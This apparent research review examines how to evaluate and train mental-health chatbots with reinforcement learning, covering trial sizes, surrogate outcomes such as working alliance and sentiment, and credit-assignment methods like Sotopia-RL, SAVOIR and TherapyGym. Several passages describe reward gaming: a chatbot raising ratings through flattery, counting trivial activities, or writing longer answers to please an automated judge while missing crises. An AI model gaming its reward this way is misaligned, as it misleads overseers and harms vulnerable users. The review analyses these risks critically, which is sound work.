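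Other projects used outcomes that respond faster. *Personalizing Exposure Therapy via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusted exercises in which people face something they fear, and measured momentary distress and skin conductance. The algorithm produced the intended level of anxiety more accurately than fixed rules did, but reaching that level during an exercise does not show that a phobia improves. *Personalized Digital Care Program Allocation for Older Adults* used a two-item depression score, but only in a simulation. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports short-term gains from an adaptive algorithm in a physical activity trial, but the main outcome at two months was not statistically significant.

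### Three ways to randomise follow-ups

In the running example, 300 follow-ups on things the user said earlier lower the final score by 2 points compared with 300 plain replies. The developer can choose between the two kinds of reply once per user, once per fortnight or before every reply.

Randomising each user once, to a single strategy, requires 282 users. Nobody switches, so the benefit of one strategy can't carry over into results for the other. The trial measures the effect of the whole strategy, including anything that builds up over six weeks, but does not show when follow-ups are most useful.

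Choosing again each fortnight seems attractive because the developer gets three comparisons from every user. The precision depends on how much scores vary from one questionnaire to the next. The six-week change has a variance of 36, of which 8 comes from measurement error in the two scores. If the other 28 is spread evenly over three fortnights, each fortnightly change has a variance of about $9.3+8=17.3$. A fortnight of follow-ups is worth two-thirds of a point, so the trial needs

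$$n=\frac{4\times 7.84\times 17.3}{3\times(2/3)^2}\approx 410 \text{ users}$$

But this assumes that the whole benefit appears in the questionnaire at the end of the same fortnight. If the follow-ups are evenly spread and their benefit lasts, half of it appears two weeks late because of the recall window. The measured effect is then a third of a point, and the trial needs about 1,600 users.

A fixed alternation between the two strategies is worse still, as this user's expected results show:

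| Fortnight | Replies | Fall from this fortnight's replies | Fall carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow-ups | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Plain | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Follow-ups | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The score falls equally in every fortnight, so the follow-ups appear to have no effect. If the developer chooses the strategy at random each fortnight instead of alternating, they can include the previous fortnight's strategy in the analysis and estimate the delayed half of the effect, though the estimate will be somewhat less precise.

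Trials that switch people between treatments usually leave a gap for the first treatment to wear off, as Louie and colleagues note. A gap won't work if the treatment teaches something. In RESiLIENT, people used the app for only 1 to 4 minutes a month after week 10, but the benefits of the skills were still there at week 26. A gap long enough to erase such a benefit would last many months and mean withholding support from people who need it.

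Of the three designs, only randomising before every reply can compare follow-ups at different moments. It estimates the effect of adding one follow-up to a conversation that already mixes replies with and without them, so it can miss a strategy that only works when used consistently. It can also make the conversation strange, for instance if the chatbot asks about a user's sister and then ignores the answer.

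Randomising both users and replies would avoid some of these problems. The developer could randomly assign half the users to a chatbot that follows up in 80% of its replies and the other half to one that does so in 20%. The groups would differ by 180 follow-ups per user, or 1.2 points, and about 780 users would be enough to detect that difference. Each reply would still be randomised with a known probability, so the developer could also use the trial to study how users respond in their next messages.

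### Limits on randomising replies to distressed people

Both replies in a randomised comparison have to be acceptable for the person who receives them. A developer can randomise between reflecting what a user has said and asking an open question, but not between giving a suicidal user a crisis number and changing the subject. The developer also cannot assume that the chatbot's usual reply is safe. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (2025) argues that stigma and inappropriate replies make language models unsafe substitutes for therapists, and notes that millions of people already use commercial chatbots, some possibly in a crisis.

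Micro-randomised trials exclude dangerous moments from randomisation. HeartSteps sent nothing to people who were driving. A mental health chatbot could similarly stop randomising and follow a fixed protocol whenever a message suggests self-harm, abuse or psychosis. The trial would then provide no evidence about which reply is best at those moments. Wolf and colleagues show that the effect of an option the trial never uses can't be identified from its data, so no statistical correction can supply that evidence.

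Excluding people altogether has a similar drawback. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* describes a micro-randomised trial that excluded anyone who had a current mental health condition, was already using mental health services or was acutely suicidal. These exclusions were cautious, but a reply that helps healthy teenagers may not help someone with severe depression.

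A style that seems harmless can also do damage over time. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers obtained informed consent, monitored participants' welfare, gave them a button to report harm and end the conversation, and explained the study's purpose at the end. Users of a commercial chatbot need at least the same protection if its developer experiments with the replies they receive.

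Trials that are large enough to find a benefit may be too small to find a serious harm. RESiLIENT issued a warning when someone's PHQ-9 score was at least 10 and they reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days. About 1% of participants triggered warnings on two consecutive occasions, too few to compare the 12 groups. If one kind of reply doubled that rate to 2%, a trial would need about 4,600 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The 282-user trial of follow-ups would have, on average, one or two such people in one group and about three in the other. Clinicians would therefore have to review cases as they arise and stop the trial if they find a serious problem, without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

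## Studies of earlier signals that could stand in for the symptom score

A developer can learn something about how a user is doing before the next questionnaire. The user answers most replies within minutes, may rate their mood every evening, and carries a phone that records movement and sleep. A surrogate is an earlier measurement of this kind, used in place of the later outcome. In the running example, one PHQ-9 score covers about 100 replies, while a daily mood rating would cover about seven and the user's next message only one.

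Measuring an earlier signal could require far fewer users. Suppose the developer scores every user message for hopefulness, and a follow-up raises the next message's score by a tenth of a standard deviation compared with a plain reply. Detecting that effect takes about 3,100 replies, which 11 users would provide, whereas detecting the average effect of a follow-up on the PHQ-9 took 85,000 users. But data from the 11 users would only show that follow-ups make the next message more hopeful.

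Using such a signal as a reward involves three separate claims. Take users' ratings of how well the chatbot understands them:

- The signal predicts the score. People who give high ratings improve more, perhaps only because people who are already recovering like everything better.
- The signal lies on the causal path. Feeling understood makes people more willing to try the exercises, and the exercises reduce their symptoms.
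- Changing the signal changes the score. This can fail even if feeling understood does help, because a chatbot could raise its ratings through flattery, which makes nobody more willing to try an exercise.

Training needs the last claim to hold for whatever changes the training produces. Most studies test only whether the signal predicts the score.

### Working alliance

The working alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks for reaching them. Ash users rated their alliance with the chatbot on a 12-item questionnaire. Hull and colleagues found that the rating at week 2 explained 9% of the variation in PHQ-9 improvement at week 6, and 11% for the GAD-7. Users who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher improved by about 1.8 points more on the PHQ-9.

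The rapidly improving users gave especially high ratings, averaging 53.0 on a scale from 12 to 60, compared with 42.4 among non-responders. But their average PHQ-9 score had already dropped below 10 by week 2, when they gave those ratings, so they may have liked Ash because they felt better. Hull and colleagues don't describe adjusting for improvement in the first two weeks.

The association between alliance and outcome is about as strong with human therapists. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites a correlation of 0.28, so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. It also cites a meta-analysis in which alliance and symptoms each predicted later changes in the other, at least early in treatment.

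Within-person studies compare each patient's alliance rating with that patient's own usual rating, so a generally trusting nature can't explain the result. *Reciprocal Dynamics of Therapeutic Alliance and Depressive Symptoms* used this method with inpatients who had persistent depression. When a patient's alliance rating rose, symptoms later fell, and a drop in symptoms was also followed by a higher alliance rating. This is better evidence that the alliance lies on the causal path, although a change of medication or good news from home could still affect both. The study also tracked the relationship over a period of treatment, so it doesn't show which remarks built it.

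Other results are weaker. In *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence*, the alliance at week 5 did not predict later improvement among 98 outpatients in cognitive behavioural therapy. But the study was small and could easily have missed correlations of the usual size, since its confidence interval for the correlation between alliance and earlier improvement ran from −0.15 to 0.43. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reviews five studies with conflicting results. In one, the alliance at week 6 predicted outcomes in face-to-face therapy but not in a combined treatment. In another, the alliance was linked to outcomes in blended treatment but not in face-to-face therapy. In a third, early alliance with an online programme predicted improvement even after adjustment for early symptom change.

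The part of the alliance that a developer rewards may also matter. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* covers an online depression programme with and without human guidance. Among guided participants, early agreement on tasks had a correlation of 0.27 with improvement on the PHQ-9, while the bond had a correlation of 0.00. Without guidance, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.19. A chatbot that learned to be as warm as possible might therefore strengthen the bond when that is the part of the alliance that helps least.

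*Exploring the Mediating Role of Working Alliance in a Peer Support Intervention* also provides little support for the bond as a mediator. When peer coaches rated their alliance with depressed older adults, only agreement on goals had a clear indirect effect, accounting for 1.9 of the 5.1 points by which depression scores fell. But the analysis treated time in the programme as the intervention, so anything that rose steadily over the eight weeks could have looked like part of the cause.

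### What people say and how they say it

Alliance ratings require a questionnaire, but a chatbot already has its users' words. Faust, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration*, used a language model to label every utterance in 751 online therapy sessions from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). They averaged the labels over each person's speaking time. The 94 clients completed the OQ-45, a distress questionnaire, before each session.

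Clients' sentiment had a correlation of −0.31 with total distress and −0.34 with the symptom subscale, so more distressed clients tended to speak more negatively. Because the questionnaire came first and asked about the previous week, the result shows that language reflects existing distress, but not that it predicts later distress.

Therapists' sentiment had almost no correlation with clients' distress (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.50 with clients' sentiment, which may be because both people were reacting to the same topics. But if a cheerful chatbot also makes users write more cheerfully, rewarding users' positive sentiment would teach the chatbot to be cheerful without reducing anyone's distress. The reward could also penalise empathy, since Chen and colleagues found more sadness in clients' next turns after empathic replies.

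The labels are also crude. In one published extract, a client says that pausing to observe their feelings has left them less overwhelmed, but the model labels the remark negative.

A stricter test is whether one session's words predict the next session's symptoms. In *Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Client Distress From Session Recordings*, models trained on 2,630 recordings from 795 clients achieved a rank correlation of 0.32 on this task. But symptoms change slowly, so someone who sounds very distressed this week will probably score high next week whatever the therapist says. To use the prediction as a reward, a developer needs to predict how much a person will change, which is harder than predicting who will be unwell.

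Researchers also estimate the alliance from text. Lalk, Steinbrenner and colleagues (2024) used the topics that came up in sessions, in *Measuring Alliance and Symptom Severity in Psychotherapy Transcripts Using Bert Topic Modeling*. *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* combines Google's language model with a standard prediction method. These models learn from unstable ratings. *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts* reports a test-retest reliability of 0.54 to 0.70 for its four-item alliance scale, compared with 0.84 for the PHQ-9. Some of that instability may be real change in the relationship.

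### The first few symptom scores

Early PHQ-9 scores predict later ones much better than alliance or language does. *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* (Prasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) used data from 45,876 clients of SilverCloud, an online therapy programme with human supporters. Clients usually answered the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every one to two weeks. A neural network predicted from each client's sequence of scores whether they would show reliable improvement by the eighth review, about 13 weeks after the start. From the third review onwards, its predictions were correct 88% of the time for the PHQ-9 and 87% for the GAD-7.

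Those figures are less impressive than they look. Only about 26% of clients reliably improved on the PHQ-9, so always predicting no reliable improvement would be right about 74% of the time. The evaluation also appears to have included predictions made at each client's last questionnaire, when the network already had the score that decided the outcome. And almost 60% of clients might leave or finish before the third review.

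The network missed clients who hardly changed at first and then improved suddenly from the fourth questionnaire on, and it was too optimistic about clients whose scores dropped sharply and then rose again. A developer who rewarded replies for early falls in scores would make the same mistakes, rewarding replies that came before a temporary dip but not those whose benefit took longer to appear.

Prasad and colleagues also counted 1,133 kinds of activity in the programme, such as viewing a page or adding a journal entry. From these counts alone, the network identified only 1.6% of the clients who improved on the PHQ-9. Adding the counts to the symptom scores raised its accuracy from 83.75% to 83.90%. These results are strong evidence against treating use of the programme as a surrogate for improvement, although developers can measure use immediately and at no cost.

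Early scores are therefore more useful as information for a critic than as a reward.

### Daily ratings and phone data

Daily ratings of mood and other symptoms are available soon after the replies, and they correlated moderately with the later PHQ-9 in the study of depressed outpatients. A developer could see whether mood improved the day after a particular reply, and compare the average of 14 days of ratings with the questionnaire score. But one evening's mood depends heavily on what happened that day.

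Phones and wearables can collect data without users having to answer questions. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on the PHQ-4, which has two questions about depression and two about anxiety. Each pair gives a score from 0 to 6. They matched each score to data on sleep, movement and phone use from the previous 14 days, the same period the questions cover.

Fan and colleagues' language model first summarises the fortnight in words, for instance noting that sleep has become irregular, and then predicts the score from the summary alone. During training, it produces eight summaries and predictions for each fortnight, and reinforcement learning favours those whose predictions are closest to the true score. They trained the model on some groups of participants and tested it on another. The average error was 1.22 points for depression and 1.24 for anxiety, compared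 with 1.26 and 1.28 for the best earlier methods.

An error of 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale, so these estimates are far too rough to judge a reply's effect on one user. The test also measured how well the model estimates people's scores, not how well it detects a change in one person. A 14-day window doesn't remove the delay either. The developer could calculate a new estimate every day, but consecutive estimates would share 13 days of data.

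Fan and colleagues describe two students who both move around less, use their phones late at night and sleep badly, although one is becoming depressed and the other has exams. Even if a model could distinguish the two students, that would not show that changing the behaviour helps. For example, a chatbot could persuade a user to put the phone down at midnight, which would improve the phone-use data even if the user then lay awake until three.

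### Combining signals into a surrogate index

No single signal is likely to capture everything a chatbot does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several by weighting each according to how well it predicts the final outcome. The developer starts with an archive of people whose early signals and final outcomes are both known, and estimates

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s,\,X=x]$$

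Here $Y$ is the final fall in the score, $S$ is the set of early signals, and $X$ is what the developer knew beforehand, such as the starting score. The developer then runs a short randomised trial that measures only the signals, and compares the average predictions:

$$\tau=\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{new chatbot}]-\mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X)\mid\text{old chatbot}]$$

Suppose the signals are mood after one week, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the number of planned activities the user has carried out. In the archive, each extra point of mood predicts a further fall of 0.8 points on the PHQ-9, and each activity predicts 0.5. In the trial, the new chatbot raises mood by 0.5 points and the number of activities by 1.2. Its estimated benefit is

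$$0.8\times0.5+0.5\times1.2=1.0\text{ point}$$

The method relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the trial, which chatbot a person gets is random, or depends only on characteristics in the data.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same signals and the same starting characteristics, the final outcome does not depend on which chatbot they had.
- Comparability: the signals predict the outcome in the same way in the trial as in the archive.

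Randomisation guarantees only the first. If the new chatbot also teaches a sleep routine that adds 0.3 points in week 5, surrogacy fails and the index misses that benefit. If half of the 0.5 points per activity arises because people do more once they are recovering, the chatbot's effect through the two signals is only 0.7 points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden influence on both the signal and the outcome can make the index wrong even when the whole effect passes through the signal. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative for such cases.

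Comparability is the assumption that training is most likely to break. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. Similarly, an archive might show that people who report more activities recover better, but a chatbot rewarded for reported activities could learn to count trivial ones, such as making a cup of tea.

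If surrogacy holds, the index can greatly reduce the number of users a trial needs. With an index that explains 9% of the variation in outcomes, as alliance did for Ash, the always-or-never trial of follow-ups would need about 25 users instead of 282. This reduction depends heavily on surrogacy. Predictions from such an index have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so follow-ups would have to raise the average alliance by more than one standard deviation to account for their 2-point benefit. If they raised it by less, the index would miss the rest of the benefit. Even if surrogacy holds, estimating the effect of one reply sent before the alliance rating would take about 2.3 million users.

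Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They built the index from data on three places and used it to predict the programme's effect in a fourth, Riverside, where a randomised trial had found that it raised employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The index predicted an effect of 1.1 points from the first three months of signals and 6.1 points from the first 18 months. The programme raised employment by 11.7 points over those 18 months, so extrapolating from that figure would have overstated the long-term benefit.

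An index can also help to choose a policy, which is closer to what a chatbot developer wants. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the goal was revenue after 18 months. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from effects on the true outcome. A policy that maximised revenue in the first six months did not detectably outperform the existing one.

### The surrogate paradox

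A treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though the two usually improve together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose a user with social anxiety is dreading a colleague's leaving party. The chatbot can reassure them that it's fine to stay at home, or it can help them plan to go for twenty minutes. Reassurance brings immediate relief, so evening mood is 1 point higher than after planning. In the developer's archive, each extra point of evening mood predicts a further 0.5-point fall in GAD-7 score. A chatbot that always reassures users in such situations would therefore seem half a point better than one that always helps them plan.

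But over the following weeks, 70% of the reassured users keep avoiding social events, compared with 40% of the others, and continued avoidance leaves people 2 points worse off. This difference leaves the reassured group 0.6 points worse off on average. If better evenings improve scores by only 0.1 points, reassurance is half a point worse than planning. A reward based on mood would therefore train the chatbot to give reassurance, even though it makes continued avoidance more likely.

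The developer could correct this by recording whether users went to the events. If the archive showed the true effects of mood and avoidance, the index would be $0.1-0.6=-0.5$, which is correct. But the developer would have to suspect in advance that avoidance matters.

Outright reversals seem to be uncommon, at least in the technology industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a widespread problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

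This is limited reassurance for a mental health chatbot. The platforms often compare early and late versions of the same measure, such as daily use now and in six months, while a mood rating and a GAD-7 score are different measures. The experts also preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from observational data, where they expected bias. Learning from experiments requires many long experiments, which few platforms have.

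The trial by Kirk and colleagues, the closest test with chatbots, found no reversal, but the early signal was still misleading. A developer who rewarded the chatbot based on people's ratings right after each conversation would have trained it to be warmer for no lasting benefit.

### Recommending topics with alliance as the reward

Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2023), in *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics*, built a system that uses a surrogate as its reward. It advises a human therapist on what to talk about next:

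1. Software converts each turn of the conversation, and each item of an alliance questionnaire, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The similarity between a turn and the items gives that turn a score for agreement on tasks, agreement on goals, or the bond.
3. A topic model assigns the turn to one of seven topics, such as play, dealing with stress, or anger and sadness.
4. Reinforcement learning looks for the sequence of topics that earns the highest alliance scores.

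Every turn therefore gets its own reward without delay. But nobody in this process rates the alliance. A patient who complains that the therapist doesn't understand their goals uses nearly the same words as a questionnaire item about being understood, so the complaint might get a high score. Errors also accumulate from one surrogate to the next. If the text score correlated at 0.5 with the real alliance, and the alliance correlated at 0.3 with improvement, the text score would explain only about 2% of the variation in improvement, unless it was related to improvement in some other way.

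Lin and colleagues trained the system on more than 950 transcripts of therapy for anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. They combined three learning algorithms with three rewards, one for each part of the alliance, and measured how often the recommended topic matched the actual topic in held-out sessions. Across all sessions, the best combination matched 64% of the time. For depression, the best of the nine combinations matched 5% of the time, which is less than the 14% or so expected from picking one of the seven topics at random.

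The 64% is hard to interpret, because Lin and colleagues did not compare it with the result of always recommending the most common topic. They describe the weaker results as trivial solutions. Several combinations had exactly the same accuracy, which could happen if they all recommended the same topic whatever the patient said.

Even much higher accuracy would only show that the system imitates therapists, because the evaluation counts a topic that differs from the therapist's as an error even if it is a better choice. The reward also changed the advice. In the depression sessions, one algorithm tended to recommend moving from anger, fear and sadness to play when the reward was agreement on tasks, but staying with the painful feelings when the reward was agreement on goals. The evaluation can't show which is better for patients, because it contains no symptom scores. To find out, researchers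 could randomly assign patients to therapists who follow one set of recommendations or the other, and compare the patients' PHQ-9 scores at the end of treatment.

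## Training experiments that divide one outcome among many replies

The topic recommender by Lin and colleagues computed a separate reward for every turn. Other researchers start with one score for a whole conversation and divide it among the replies. A chatbot developer would have to do the same with a PHQ-9 score. The researchers developed two such methods in Sotopia, a simulated environment where language models play characters with private goals, such as persuading a friend to watch a comedy. When the conversation ends, another language model rates how far each character achieved their goal on a scale from 0 to 10.

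### Sotopia-RL: asking a language model what mattered

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, describe a method that works like this:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, plays both characters in a set of conversations, and each character gets a final score.
2. A language model reads each finished conversation and rates how much each of a character's utterances contributed to the goal.
3. The method turns each rating into a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the final score.
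4. It does the same for two other aims, maintaining the relationship and learning new information, and averages the three results.
5. A smaller model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation up to that utterance, without seeing what came later.
6. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes 16 versions of its next utterance. The smaller model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring versions more probable.

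The third step is the formula

$$r_t = G\cdot\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$$

where $G$ is the final score and $\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$ is the fraction for utterance $a_t$ in the whole conversation $\tau$. If the comedy fan scores 9 and the decisive utterance was an offer to buy the friend a drink, that offer might get a fraction of 1 and a reward of 9. A remark with a fraction of one third would get 3, and a goodbye would get nothing. The rewards don't have to add up to 9.

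Yu and colleagues compared ways of assigning the score in 14 difficult scenarios:

| How the method assigned the score | Goal score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.76 |
| Full score to every utterance | 5.61 |
| Full score to one chosen utterance | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the score | 6.74 |
| Separate rating for each utterance | 7.21 |
| Separate ratings, averaged over three aims | 7.81 |

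Giving every utterance the full score made the chatbot worse than before reinforcement learning. With those labels, the smaller model has to predict the final score from the conversation so far, as a critic does. One utterance probably changes that prediction too little to guide training. Training also worked better when the language model could see the rest of the conversation while rating each utterance. When it could not, the trained chatbot scored only 6.69.

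Human raters, who scored 28 conversations per method, found about half the gain that GPT-4o did. They gave the full method 5.89 and an earlier training method 5.41, while GPT-4o gave them 7.81 and 6.84. Adding the two extra aims raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. GPT-4o may have scored longer answers higher, as the trained model wrote 77 words per utterance, up from 37 before reinforcement learning. Across all 90 scenarios, the model got worse at keeping its character's secrets, which the reward did not cover.

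The ranking of the methods is not very stable either. When Yu and colleagues used the smaller models just to pick the best of several chatbot replies, without training the chatbot further, the version with three aims reached only 6.85, while the version whose shares add up reached 7.20.

### SAVOIR: removing utterances and simulating what follows

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, object that Sotopia-RL has no theory behind its ratings, and that it judges an utterance only by how the conversation happened to turn out. An opening that would usually lead to a good deal gets little credit if this particular deal fell through. Their method removes utterances and simulates what would happen next:

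1. Take a finished conversation and choose a subset of one character's utterances to keep.
2. Delete the character's other utterances, along with the partner's responses to them.
3. Have two language models continue the conversation from there to the end, twice, and average the final scores. This average is the value of the subset.
4. Repeat for many subsets.
5. Calculate how much each utterance adds on average when it joins a subset.

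The result of the last step is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should share what they earn together. For utterance $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ utterances, it is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the value of subset $S$, and the fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the utterances could join.

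With two replies, the calculation is short. Suppose a chatbot helps a user plan a walk and later asks how it went, and suppose a developer somehow knew the average fall in the PHQ-9 score for all four versions of the conversation:

| Replies kept | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Plan only | 2.1 |
| Question only | 2.0 |
| Both | 2.5 |

The plan adds 0.1 points if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins after the question. The question adds nothing if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second. Their Shapley values are

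$$\phi_{\text{plan}}=\frac{0.1+0.5}{2}=0.3,\qquad \phi_{\text{question}}=\frac{0+0.4}{2}=0.2$$

These add up to 0.5, the full benefit of having both replies. Removing one reply at a time from the complete conversation would credit 0.5 to the plan and 0.4 to the question, which counts most of the benefit twice.

The four versions correspond to the four groups of a simple factorial trial, and for two replies the Shapley value equals the average effect measured in such a trial. It can therefore mislead in the same way as the average effect of cognitive restructuring did in the RESiLIENT trial. In the example, asking about the walk is worth 0.4 points if the chatbot has already helped plan one and nothing if it hasn't, so the Shapley value of 0.2 is wrong in both cases. The earlier conversation shows which case applies, so choosing the next reply requires the advantage, which depends on what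 has already been said.

SAVOIR then rescales the values in each conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. In one of Feng and colleagues' worked examples, raw values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 become 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0, so the last utterance gets no credit even though it helped a little. With only two replies, the plan would get 10 and the question 0, even if their raw values were nearly equal. Rescaling also gives the best reply in a useless conversation the same 10 as the best reply in a very helpful one.

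SAVOIR scored 7.18 on the difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% improvement on Sotopia-RL, which scored 6.68 in their own run. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in this setting, which would make the two methods practically equal. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the partner, SAVOIR scored 6.64 and Sotopia-RL scored 6.54.

The full method scored 7.18, compared with 6.89 using only the simulated continuations and 6.96 using only Shapley values. The Shapley-only score is hard to interpret because, according to the paper, that version replaced the value of each subset with the final outcome of the complete conversation. Taken literally, this would give every subset the same value and every utterance zero credit. The differences are also small, since weighting the three aims equally was enough to lower the full method's score to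 6.98.

Five expert annotators judged SAVOIR's credit fairer than Sotopia-RL's in 67% of comparisons, and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 16%. SAVOIR's credit is therefore closer to human intuition about which utterances helped, but the annotators couldn't check whether that intuition was right.

### Using these methods with a symptom score

In Sotopia, the model that gives the final score reads the same conversation as the model that divides that score among the replies, so anything that affected the score is in the text. But a PHQ-9 score also reflects events that the user may never mention. A language model asked to explain a three-point fall would distribute credit among the replies even if the cause was a new antidepressant.

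SAVOIR also needs to replay the conversation, which is a problem with real users. Language models can continue a shortened conversation hundreds of times in minutes. With a real user, each of the four versions of the walk conversation would take another six weeks, and the user would have to forget the previous attempt. Some versions would also make no sense, because the chatbot would ask about a walk the user had never planned.

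Longer conversations make this worse. SAVOIR must test the full conversation, the empty one, each reply alone, and the conversation with each reply removed in turn. A conversation with 300 replies therefore requires at least 602 subsets, but the method allows only 200.

Sotopia-RL needs no replays, so a developer could apply it to stored conversations with real PHQ-9 scores. But the language model's ratings would then largely decide what the chatbot learns. Suppose the model believes that reassurance matters a lot and gives it a fraction of 0.9, while activity plans get 0.3. In reality, reassurance has no effect and each plan lowers the score by 0.02 points. If users improve by 2 points on average, the average rewards are

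$$\text{reassurance: } 0.9\times 2.00=1.80,\qquad \text{plan: } 0.3\times 2.02\approx 0.61$$

Training would favour reassurance by three to one. For the symptom data to reverse this, users who received a plan would have to improve three times as much as those who received reassurance.

The formula can also penalize good replies when a user gets worse. If a user's parent dies and the score rises by 4 points, $G$ is −4. A thoughtful condolence with a fraction of 1 then gets a reward of −4, while an irrelevant remark with a fraction of 0 gets no penalty. Sotopia's goal score can't go below zero, so Yu and colleagues did not have this problem with that score.

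A developer could correct much of this by subtracting the average fall before multiplying:

$$r_t=(G-b)\cdot\mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$$

With $b=2$, reassurance gets 0 points on average and a plan gets $0.3\times0.02=0.006$, so the plan now correctly ranks higher. But the estimate again includes all the noise in users' scores. With a standard deviation of 6, detecting an effect of 0.02 points takes about 2.8 million users. The first formula seems to need less data only because most of its information comes from the language model's judgments.

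Several checks by Yu and colleagues support the quality of those opinions. GPT-4o's ratings of utterances correlated at 0.64 to 0.77 with those of four human annotators, and different language models agreed with one another at above 0.7. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy in therapy than in bargaining, because a transcript shows whether a buyer accepted an offer but not whether an empathic remark lowered a score two weeks later. People and models that have learned the same theory of therapy will also make the same mistakes.

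RUDDER and critics learn from outcome data how each reply changes the predicted outcome. They are less biased because they don't start with such a theory, but this also leaves them with too little information.

### Rewarding good technique

Developers of therapy-related systems have mostly avoided symptom scores and rewarded what they consider good practice. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, train a chatbot to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to simulated patients. Each session has ten turns, five from the chatbot and five from the patient. A language model then rates the session on nine skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to assess human therapists. The skills include setting an agenda, working collaboratively and assigning homework. The reward is

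$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{\text{skill}_i}{6}-\sum_{j=1}^{4}\lambda_j\,\text{violation}_j$$

where each skill has a score from 0 to 6, and each violation is 1 if it occurred and 0 otherwise. The violations are giving medical opinions or medication advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or impaired daily functioning. The weights $w_i$ and $\lambda_j$ set how much each item counts.

TherapyGym gives every reply in a session the same credit for this reward. The chatbot holds four sessions with the same simulated patient, and the credit depends on how each session compares with the other three. An earlier section described this blunt method for 300 replies over six weeks. It works better here because there are only five replies to credit and the simulated patient can start again from the same point.

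Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating gave the chatbot an average skill score of 0.10 before training and 0.60 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language model's ratings rose similarly, from 0.16 to 0.59, so the chatbot had not just learned to exploit quirks of the automatic judge. The clinicians' average violation rate fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but the trained chatbot still failed to address a crisis in 20% of the rated sessions and failed to address impaired functioning in 40%. When Huang and colleagues trained the chatbot without safety penalties, its violation rate as judged by the language model was 0.43 instead of 0.13. A chatbot can evidently learn to sound like a skilled therapist while overlooking danger, unless the reward penalises such failures.

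This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach recognisable technique. It doesn't show that patients would improve, because the study had no real patients. Huang and colleagues leave real-world and long-term outcomes to future work.

### Rewarding disclosure and progress through a session

Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSAGE*, do give each reply its own reward. DeepSAGE divides a first session of cognitive behavioural therapy into eleven stages, from greeting the client to asking for feedback. At each turn, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses one of seven intentions, such as giving support or identifying feelings, and a language model writes the reply. The reward at turn $t$ is

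$$R_t=\alpha\,\text{Rel}_t+(1-\alpha)\,\text{SDC}_t-\lambda T_t$$

$\text{Rel}_t$ measures how well the reply fits the client's words and the goal of the stage, and $\text{SDC}_t$ measures how much the client discloses. $T_t$ is the number of turns spent in the stage so far, so the last term discourages staying in a stage for long.

The disclosure measure counts first-person pronouns and mentions of topics such as family, work and past experiences. The chatbot would therefore earn a high reward if a client wrote "I ruin everything for my family and I always have." The disclosure may be useful, but the reward would be just as high if the chatbot had encouraged the client to brood.

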